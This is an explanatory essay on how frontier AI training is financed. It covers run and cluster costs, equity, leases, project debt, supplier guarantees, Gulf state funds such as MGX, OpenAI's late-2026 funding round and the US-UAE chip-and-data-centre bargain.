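# Who pays for frontier AI training: state funds, consortia, and what their money changes

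## What a frontier training run costs and how it is paid for

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It runs for weeks or months on a cluster, a large set of AI chips wired together to train one model. The cluster processes text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. The companies that carry out these runs are called frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division.

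The largest clusters now cost tens of billions of dollars. Few companies can cover that from their own earnings, so developers also raise money from stock markets, lenders, chip suppliers and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. AI policy researchers disagree about whether it matters who pays. A payer might earn only interest, or it might gain votes, a board seat, a supply of chips or a data centre in its own country, any of which could change how a developer handles risk or who is accountable for it.

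People quote three different sums as "the cost" of frontier AI. In 2026, one training run costs somewhere between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars, a leading cluster for such runs costs tens of billions, and the largest independent developers spend tens of billions a year on computing.

### The cost of one run

A run uses up part of a cluster's working life, much as a long journey uses up part of a lorry's. That gives the formula:

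cost of a run = (price of the cluster × share of the cluster used × length of the run ÷ service life) + energy + staff

If a $50 billion cluster lasts four years and spends four months entirely on one training run, the run uses a twelfth of the hardware's value, about $4.2 billion. Electricity adds much less. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the economics of AI, has published a power price, cooling overhead and average load for a typical American site of one gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor). Those inputs imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year, or $0.2 billion for the run. Developers seldom publish staff costs for individual models, but 300 people at $1 million each would add $0.3 billion, bringing the total to about $4.7 billion. The cluster's owner, though, has to secure the full $50 billion first and recover the rest of the hardware's cost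 through other runs and paying customers.

Current estimates for a gigawatt of data center capacity go up to $50 billion, which Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang has given as an upper figure, according to The Information. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, electrical plant and the rest. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* uses a later model with $38 billion in upfront costs and $0.9 billion a year in running costs. After spreading the upfront costs over the equipment's life and allowing investors a return, Epoch AI estimates that the whole gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $2.8 billion for four months.

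The cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they last only three years, Epoch AI's yearly figure rises to about $13 billion and the four-month run to $4.3 billion. If they last seven, the figures fall to $7 billion and $2.3 billion. Improving chips and training methods also limit how long a run is worth continuing, because a developer that starts later can overtake one that began earlier on older equipment. Epoch includes this opportunity cost in its estimate of the longest worthwhile run.

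Outside estimates suggest that real runs have cost less than the worked example. A 2024 study by Epoch AI applied the hardware and energy parts of the formula, without staff, to 45 models that had ranked among the ten largest users of computing power at their release. It found that the cost of a frontier run had grown 2.4-fold a year. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gave figures about twice as high on average. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which carries Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have meant an eighteen-fold rise. Growth may have slowed to about a doubling each year, or the most expensive recent runs may be missing, since Epoch can only estimate models about which something is public.

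Outsiders who cannot see a developer's accounts have to estimate the cost of a training run from the number of arithmetic operations in it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) divide that number by the operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the price of a chip-hour. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they assumed that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed during the main phase of training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $120 million to $560 million. Any published price for a single run should carry error bars of about that width.

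Industry figures are higher. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, put the cost of training one frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, and thought a developer would need $20 billion to $30 billion of revenue to recover that. A run that filled one of the newest clusters could cost that much, as the worked example did, but the figure also looks like the cost of developing a model from start to finish. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival that can copy the results should need to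 spend much less, though Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to confirm this.

### Clusters, build-outs and yearly bills

No one has carried out a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars. A $500 million run whose cost grew 2.4-fold a year would take about six years to reach $100 billion. Sums in the hundreds of billions apply instead to the build-out, the construction over several years of many clusters that will serve many runs and many users. OpenAI's Stargate programme with Oracle and SoftBank has a target of ten gigawatts, and Quartz (2026) cites an estimate of more than $400 billion for the roughly seven gigawatts planned so far. A single site could come closer to such sums than a single run could. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports Epoch AI's projection that one leading cluster could cost up to $200 billion within a few years.

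A developer's yearly spending on compute (computing power) covers all its training runs, experiments and service to users, on both owned and rented machines. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in total in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on serving customers. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone it spent nearly $10 billion. Epoch AI calculates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and expects OpenAI to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If public estimates of run costs are even roughly right, the final training run is a shrinking share of what investors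 pay for, and most of their money goes to experiments and the capacity to serve customers.

Spending commitments are larger still, and headlines often present them as money already spent. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. Those payments are due over many years.

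### Ways of paying, and who loses if demand fails

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers have to order computing capacity before they know how many customers will want it, and that ordering too much shrinks their margins. Each way of paying for the capacity puts that risk on different people.

A technology company with a profitable business can pay for a cluster out of its own earnings and own it without giving outsiders a new claim on it. If demand fails, its existing shareholders take the loss, cushioned by income from advertising or software. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together put $413 billion into capital projects in 2025, and Quartz reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by these four and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, at which point the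 group as a whole must borrow, sell shares or run down savings. Developers without an older, profitable business run out of internal cash much sooner. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of a gigawatt-scale cluster.

A company that sells equity, or shares in itself, never has to repay the money it raises. Shareholders are the first to lose money if the company does badly, and they can lose all of it. In return they own a portion of any future profit and often get some control through votes, board seats, vetoes and rights to information. The amount of control varies a good deal. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public could buy 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, with one vote per share. A single share held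 by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and a trust elects most of the board. The company's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

Equity can also help a company get chips without being spent. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, with $131 billion of it still on hand. Very little of that money had bought chips. It presumably helps convince the landlords and lenders who do buy them that Anthropic can keep paying.

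Leasing lets a developer use a cluster that somebody else has financed. Anthropic pays SpaceX, a rival developer, $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for capacity in its Colossus data centres, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year*. The owner keeps the machines when the lease ends, and the length of the lease largely determines who carries the risk. On a short lease, the owner must find another tenant if demand drops, so it charges more. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals, and the company blamed it for most of its third-quarter operating loss.

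On a long lease the developer carries the risk, especially under a take-or-pay contract, which requires it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's payments are fixed while its customers can leave whenever they like. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend up to that amount and to set up its own data centres.

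Many leased data centres are financed with debt. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds (which lend directly to companies) provide the money in return for interest and a claim on the assets. They don't share in the gains if AI turns out to be hugely profitable, and they lose money only if the borrower stops paying and the collateral sells for less than the loan. The borrower is usually a project company, a separate firm that owns one data-centre project and borrows against its rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces about $15.2 billion of such loans to five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which a firm called Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Lenders to one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State, receive 7.75 per cent interest.

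Supplier finance is the least familiar of these arrangements and among the most important. A company that profits from selling the equipment promises to cover part of the lenders' losses, so that they will fund customers they would otherwise think too risky. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), has done this for Anthropic. A group of lenders, led by funds of the investment firm Apollo, committed $34.5 billion to a project company that buys more than a gigawatt of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders committed the money at the start but release it in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives.

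If Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the sale of the machines. The proceeds go first to the senior lenders, who put up $30 billion in two portions of $6 billion and $24 billion. If the proceeds fall short, Broadcom makes up the difference, to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The junior lenders, who put up the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, then receive whatever is left. They charge 8.5 per cent because they are paid last, while the $24 billion portion costs 5.75 per cent. The gap of 2.75 percentage points, applied to $24 billion, is worth $660 million a year. The guarantee saves at most this much, because the senior lenders also accept a lower rate for being paid first.

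Broadcom gets chip sales in return for its guarantees. Google has made a similar promise to the lenders behind the five data centres in case Fluidstack fails to pay its rent, and at Lake Mariner it received rights to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf. The weakness of supplier finance is that the same slump hurts both the borrower and the guarantor. If demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom would lose chip orders just as its guarantees fell due.

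These deals can also be used to check the cost estimates. Dividing $15.2 billion by 1.43 gigawatts gives about $10.6 billion of building debt per gigawatt. Adding the $34.5 billion for the chips brings the total to roughly $45 billion, which is between Epoch's estimate of $38 billion and Huang's of $50 billion.

Public support covers grants, cheap loans, tax relief, guarantees and state purchases of shares. Taxpayers bear the loss. In return they may get data centres in their own country, reserved computing time or a stake in the company, or they may get nothing enforceable. Tax relief is easy to overlook. In its model of an American data centre, Epoch AI sets sales tax on the equipment at zero, because most states exempt it, and also allows for cuts in property tax. Announced subsidies can be smaller than they look. The European Union invited bids in July 2026 for seven "AI gigafactories"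 with a headline value of €30 billion, but Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, found only about €1 billion of public money firmly committed.

### The payers, and five positions on who should pay

Several kinds of payer often take part in one deal. In October 2026 OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from new and existing investors. According to Stanciuc, funds from the United Arab Emirates were discussing as much as $10 billion of it. One of them was MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment firm, whose founding partners were the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the technology company G42. BlackRock, the American asset manager, was also in talks, as were the endowment of the University of California and two venture capital firms that already owned shares. MGX holds stakes in three competing developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division).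 MGX and BlackRock also run a $30 billion infrastructure consortium with Microsoft and Nvidia. An infrastructure consortium is a group of investors, suppliers and customers that jointly finances and owns data centres.

A payer's influence over a developer depends on more than how much it pays. Safety leverage is the ability to change what a developer does about risk, either through formal control rights or by withholding something the developer needs. A lender with no vote might have safety leverage if the developer cannot build without the next loan. Governments can have it without investing. The home state, whose law governs the developer, is usually the United States. It can require an export licence, which is permission to ship controlled goods such as advanced chips to a named buyer or country. The host state, where the computers are located, controls the land, the power supply and the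 local courts.

There are five common positions on who should pay for frontier AI. Some people think private capital can cover the whole cost through profits, share sales and loans, so states need not invest. Others welcome money from Gulf monarchies and other partner states because it speeds up the build-out and ties those countries to American technology before China can supply them. Opponents of such deals argue that authoritarian governments should neither own part of frontier AI nor host it, since a stake or a data centre gives them influence that is hard to take back. A fourth group wants the home government to fund developers or own part of them, so that the public shares in the returns and gets a say over risks it already bears. A fifth group favours a state consortium, in which several governments jointly fund and govern one AI project so that no single company or country controls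 the result.

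## The case that private capital can pay without states

The argument that states need not pay for frontier AI starts from how much private companies already spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to put roughly $740 billion into capital projects in 2026. At that rate, they would spend $49 billion in about 24 days. Abu Dhabi's MGX raised that amount for its first fund, which *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) ranks among the biggest pools of money ever raised purely for AI.

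On this view, state money is convenient for a developer because one fund can invest a very large sum, but it isn't necessary. If the fund withdrew, other investors would buy the shares, perhaps at a slightly lower price. Supporters also argue that private investors have reason to ask for proper accounts and to refuse a price that looks too high, because they, not taxpayers, bear the loss if they get it wrong.

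### Profits, loans and share sales

Only part of the $740 billion goes into frontier training, because it pays for everything the four companies build, including data centres for ordinary cloud customers. A good deal of it still reaches developers without such profits, which rent the clusters and sell shares to the clusters' owners. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon among the investors, along with about two dozen others. Google's and Broadcom's profits back loans that pay for Anthropic's buildings and chips.

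Those loans total almost $50 billion, so lenders have committed about as much to equip one developer as MGX raised for its whole first fund. Project companies owe most of this debt. Anthropic itself owes only $6.2 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*), though it calls even that "substantial". Borrowing has also become more expensive.

The large technology companies rely more on borrowing than they used to. If Epoch AI's projection for the third quarter of 2026 is right, their profits no longer cover their spending, and the case for private capital depends on their continued access to bond markets.

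The best evidence that the stock market can pay for frontier training came in November 2026, when Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, more shares and a higher price than the company had planned. The total was about a third more than the midpoint of the original plan. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares, so about $79 billion went to the company.

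SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, the record before Anthropic's, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total reached $85.7 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The two frontier developers thus raised $167 billion from stock-market investors in under six months, although SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites and will not spend all of the proceeds on AI.

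Anthropic went public in a poor month for AI shares. Prices had fallen, Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and investors who once expected Anthropic to be valued at about $2 trillion had lowered that to $1.5 trillion. Dan Ives, a partner at the investment firm Yorkville Ives, told Ortutay that the pricing "shows strong demand among investors". The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, though investors in popular listings routinely ask for more than they expect to get.

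Counting the cash it already held, Anthropic now has roughly $210 billion. Ortutay reports that the company has promised to spend about $900 billion, of which $70 billion is due in the next 12 months. At that pace, the cash would cover three years of these bills without any revenue from customers. It would cover less than a quarter of the full $900 billion, so the later years depend on revenue Anthropic has yet to earn or on further investment.

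### What the state funds have put in

State-backed investors are nonetheless present in nearly every large share sale by an independent frontier developer.

| Share sale | Amount | Valuation | State-backed investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private round, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX, as a co-leader |
| SpaceX, listing, June 2026 | $85.7 billion | | MGX holds shares |
| Anthropic, listing, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | MGX, adding to its stake |
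| Anthropic, private round | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX; Qatar's QIA |
| Anthropic, earlier private round | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, as a co-leader |
| xAI, private round | $20 billion | | MGX |
| OpenAI, private round, November 2026 | $11 billion paid in | $1.25 trillion | A UAE group including MGX |

These sales total about $415 billion, less than seven months of the four technology companies' capital spending. Most of the MGX entries come from Varghese (2026), *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. The QIA is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* describes its purchase as a repeat investment.

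It is harder to establish how much of the $415 billion came from states, because developers usually announce a round's total and name some of the investors without giving the size of each cheque. One holding, MGX's stake in Anthropic, can be roughly estimated. An MGX spokesperson put the paper gain on its shares at about $20 billion at the first day's close, when the company was worth about $1.75 trillion. A stake must be worth more than the gain on it, so MGX owns more than 1.1 per cent of Anthropic. If it had paid, on average, the price of the $65 billion round, it would own a little under 3 per cent. It bought some shares for far less than that and others at the listing price, so a fair guess is between 1 and 3 per cent.

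The $49 billion in MGX's fund is not all state money either. Dina reports that it came from regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutions, and that Abu Dhabi had not relied on outside investors in this way before. Some of what looks like state finance is therefore private savings invested by a state-backed manager. That supports the private-capital case on the source of the money, but MGX chooses the companies, and its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

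The fund closed $4 billion above its target, and MGX says it has invested in 14 companies. Besides the three rival developers, MGX has backed Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications on their own data, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind. MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers and committed a further $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX plans a campus of up to three gigawatts with the public investment bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral. Mistral would get priority access to the computers. At $38 billion to $50 billion a gigawatt, the campus at full size would cost $114 billion to $150 billion, two to three times the whole fund.

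That last figure suggests that the 24-day comparison makes state money look smaller than it is. Nobody expects MGX to pay for the campus alone. An investor that puts up a quarter of a project's cost can borrow the rest, so $49 billion would support almost $200 billion of building, or four to five gigawatts. MGX also invests alongside its Abu Dhabi backers, including Mubadala, a $385 billion fund. However, a fund can spend its capital only once, while the technology companies earn new profits every year. And if three-quarters of the money is borrowed, even a very large state fund depends on the loan markets.

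Anthropic could probably have done without state investors. Its $30 billion and $65 billion rounds supplied about two-thirds of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026, and it had spent very little of that. If state funds had stayed away and both rounds had shrunk by a third, the company would still have had about $100 billion in the bank before its listing. MGX's paper profit supports the same conclusion, since plenty of private investors would have liked to own a holding that gained $20 billion, though nobody could have been sure of that gain when the company was valued at $380 billion.

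### OpenAI's unfinished round

OpenAI is a harder case, because it needed money in the same autumn and had no stock market listing through which to raise it. In September 2026 it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Stanciuc points out that a lead investor normally negotiates the valuation and others follow, but OpenAI presented its valuation as fixed before it had a lead.

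Then AI shares fell. By the end of October some investors had reduced their commitments and OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). On 6 November investors paid in the first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. They included MGX and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The American investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price also took part, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

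The UAE money seems to have been the largest single contribution. According to *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, published by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 on the day of that first payment, the UAE group had committed billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments of a few hundred million.

The round was still open in early December. CNBC put the total at $15 billion on 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Three weeks later, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cited the Financial Times' figure of about $11 billion and its report that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. The $15 billion may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. OpenAI declined to comment on the first payment, so the public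 does not know what rights came with the shares, only the price and OpenAI's plan to take the money in two parts. The price fell short of OpenAI's hopes, but $1.25 trillion is still 47 per cent more than the company was worth in March.

Investors had reasons for caution that were specific to OpenAI. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that they found its finances opaque and worried about how fast it was spending. It lost $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter, more than Anthropic has lost since it was founded. In September it told investors to expect annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. While OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion round, other investors spent four times that amount on Anthropic shares. An investor in both companies told the newspaper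 that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO.

Defenders of private finance can point out that investors without a clear view of the accounts held back, and that OpenAI had to accept less money at a lower price. But the largest investment apparently came from funds tied to a government. If other investors thought OpenAI should get less, the UAE group's money partly offset their caution. MGX may simply have liked the price, though. It was making its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI when it co-led the March round, so it probably knew the company better than a newcomer would.

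### Could OpenAI have managed without it?

The UAE contribution was small relative to OpenAI's losses. If it was $3 billion, which is consistent with the reports, it made up more than a quarter of the first $11 billion but would cover only about three weeks of losses at the third quarter's rate. The full $11 billion would cover ten or eleven weeks, or somewhat longer, since an operating loss can include costs that use no cash, such as pay in shares. The $122 billion from March equals nine quarters of such losses. On these numbers, OpenAI was not about to run out of money in November, so its investors did not rescue it.

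The UAE money more likely held up OpenAI's valuation. If OpenAI had raised the full $20 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, the new investors would have received about 2.3 per cent of the company. At $1.25 trillion they would get about 1.6 per cent. Existing shareholders would therefore have given up another 0.7 per cent of the company to do without a state investor. This strongly supports the case for private capital, because a company that can replace state money by giving up that much more equity does not need a government.

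The calculation assumes that enough buyers would have invested at the lower price, which is doubtful. One adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested, and that closing the round had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing shareholders. Investors who object to the accounts may not buy at a discount either. A sharp fall in valuation could also alarm the landlords and suppliers to whom OpenAI has promised more than $665 billion for chips and data centres, a figure that Deutscher takes from The Information. If they asked for bigger deposits or higher rents, OpenAI's computing costs could rise by much more than the discount on the shares.

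The money also helped OpenAI delay its listing. OpenAI had postponed it to 2027 at the earliest, saying it wanted to concentrate on AI safety, and Faisal now reports a date in the first half of that year. A developer that delays a listing needs private backers in the meantime, so if OpenAI's stated reason was the real one, state funds helped pay for a delay made on safety grounds. Their help was probably modest, given how much OpenAI had raised in March. Without it, OpenAI could have listed sooner or spent less. It was also working with banks to sell shares to wealthy individuals and small investors. These were all private options, though each would have had drawbacks.

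金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资 多家基金或组建财团注资最高100亿美元* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have turned to Middle Eastern investors several times in recent years as their bills for chips, data centres and power have grown. This does not prove that they lacked alternatives, because a fund that can commit billions in one negotiation is useful even when a company could persuade dozens of smaller investors instead. Anthropic had plenty of alternatives by late 2026, while OpenAI had fewer and more expensive ones. State money therefore mattered most to OpenAI, which had large losses and could not yet raise money on the stock market.

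The claim that private capital can pay without states would be much harder to defend if investors withdrew from every developer at once. That did not happen in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell but investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of Anthropic. In such a slump, state funds might be the only buyers left, or they might withdraw too. In early October, the UAE funds were discussing investing as much as $10 billion in OpenAI. A month later, after AI shares fell, they had reportedly committed an unspecified number of billions to a round that had shrunk by a third.

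## The case for taking money from Gulf and other partner states

If OpenAI could have filled its share sale without Abu Dhabi, as seems likely, supporters of state money need another reason to include it. Most of their reasons concern what comes with the money, such as electricity supplies and customers for American chips. The supporters include the Trump administration, OpenAI, Gulf officials and some Washington think tanks.

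Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres on their territory and to adapt ChatGPT for their citizens, in return for investment in Stargate. It hoped to sign up ten countries or regions at first. OpenAI calls the result "democratic AI", meaning that people choose how they use AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and suppliers compete in a free market. The term fits OpenAI better than the first country to join, the UAE, which is a federation of monarchies. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the programme, because it needs to expand around the world for its huge investments to pay off, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

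### The 2025 bargain

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus there that G42 and American companies would build. In exchange, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit.

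For each gigawatt of data centres in Abu Dhabi, the UAE must therefore help pay for another in the United States. At $38 billion to $50 billion a gigawatt, the five gigawatts in the United States would cost $190 billion to $250 billion, though Emirati investors could borrow much of that. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in American industries over ten years, so these data centres would take up less than a fifth of the pledge.

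Washington also planned to approve exports of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year to the UAE, a fifth of them for G42, and the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). The Commerce Department had issued the first licences by October 2025, after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching sum. These licences covered chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, and none for G42, so the UAE was apparently matching the value of chips it would not own.

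It is hard to tell how much computing capacity the bargain adds in the United States. Buying part of an existing data centre counts as investment but adds no computing power, and as of October 2025 the UAE had not broken its $1.4 trillion pledge down into projects. The pledge works out at $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output, which Fortune (2025) puts at roughly $540 billion. Washington could enforce the bargain more easily when every shipment needed a licence, but since July 2026 approved Emirati organisations have been able to receive AI chips without individual licences (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*).

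### What the Gulf states want

Matching the value of somebody else's chips makes sense for a government that wants more than a financial return. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both want income that does not depend on oil. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, describes data centres as central to the region's plans for growth beyond oil and gas. Marks's *The Landlord Question* describes Saudi interest in an exchange for computing power, through which the kingdom could influence long-term prices much as OPEC does for crude oil.

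Gulf states also want AI capacity at home. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, plans to build more than six gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes an agreement under which the UAE would become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

Closer military ties with Washington are part of the attraction for Gulf governments. Trump and the Saudi crown prince concluded economic and defence agreements together in November 2025 (White House, *Fact Sheet* on the Saudi partnership, 2025). *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that computing power will bind the United States to the Gulf much as oil did. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists as a risk that Washington may have to make new security commitments to defend clusters abroad. Gulf governments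 would benefit from such commitments, and their need is pressing because Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

### Money that can wait

Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, described Emirati investment in American data centres as part of a "long-term strategy" in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025). Supporters of state money say it can wait longer for returns than ordinary finance can. A venture capital fund usually has about ten years to return its investors' money, and a lender wants interest much sooner. At Lake Mariner's rate, interest on a $10 billion loan would cost $775 million a year. A state fund can buy shares, receive nothing for a decade and still not need to sell.

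This helps a developer only if the fund has no outside deadlines and the developer cannot find equally patient money elsewhere. Both conditions are doubtful. MGX's outside investors will want their money back at some point, and Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from outsiders too. A stock market listing also provides patient money, because shareholders who tire of waiting sell their shares to somebody else and the company keeps the cash.

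Supporters can reply that MGX invests alongside Abu Dhabi's own funds, and that state-backed companies kept building the Abu Dhabi campus during the American war with Iran. That is good evidence of commitment to a project at home. Nobody knows whether the same funds would keep buying shares in an American developer through several bad years, because MGX is only about two years old. Their willingness to do so would matter most to an unlisted developer such as OpenAI.

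### Power, land and permits

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in January 2026 that the Abu Dhabi campus could take some of the energy burden off the United States (Combs 2026, *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*). American resistance to data centres has grown since then. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute, cites a survey in which opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months, and a Gallup poll that put it at 70 per cent. New York's governor has signed a statewide moratorium on permits for large new sites (Salo 2026, *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*).

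Gulf governments own the power stations and the land, issue the permits and control the investment funds. A developer can therefore settle in one negotiation what would take separate talks with a utility, a county and a lender in the United States. *AI infrastructure is an energy decision before it is a technology decision*, an opinion article in Energy Connects, also cites cheap electricity. Industrial users pay 3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, compared with more than 15 cents in Germany and Ireland. By the article's calculation, that difference would save a 500-megawatt campus about $5.78 billion over 15 years.

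The saving of $385 million a year is small compared with the cost of 500 megawatts of capacity, which is more than $4 billion a year on Epoch AI's figures. The saving would be smaller still compared with an American site, where electricity makes up only about 7 per cent of the yearly cost. Even free power in the Gulf would not change much, so the argument has to rest on speed.

Brookings notes that the United States has one of the world's fastest times to power, the wait before a new site gets electricity. In Abu Dhabi, the first 500 megawatts should come online in 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. That is a tenth of the campus, about a year and a half after the announcement. The matching bargain also limits how much pressure the campus takes off American communities, because every gigawatt built in Abu Dhabi comes with a promise to finance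 another in the United States, where it will need land, power and willing neighbours.

Supporters can answer that America may lose its advantage if more states follow New York, and that moving half the new capacity abroad is better than moving none. This argument works well for computers that answer users' questions, which respond faster when they are near the user. OpenAI expects its one-gigawatt cluster on the campus to serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. The argument is weaker for training runs, which can take place almost anywhere with enough power, including the United States.

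Trump has cast doubt on the plan. In August 2026 he criticised American communities that resisted data centres, writing that "there are plenty of other places that want them" (Washington Examiner, *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers*). On 20 November he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) identifies a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Such a tax would hurt the Gulf states as hosts of data centres, but they could still invest in American sites.

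### Drawing partners away from Chinese suppliers

Sacks thinks the country whose chips and models the rest of the world uses will win the AI race. He compares the contest with the 1990s, when Microsoft and Intel came to dominate desktop computing through partnerships. A country that fills its data centres with Nvidia chips and trains its engineers to use them will find it expensive to switch. Buying shares in American developers also gives it a financial interest in their success. MGX's $20 billion paper gain on Anthropic, for example, would shrink if Chinese developers took the lead.

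G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is the best example of a Gulf partner moving away from Chinese technology. Lawfare, a national security publication, reports that after G42 made a deal with Microsoft in April 2024, it sold its holdings in Chinese companies and removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to the US, says the country is now "all in on American tech".

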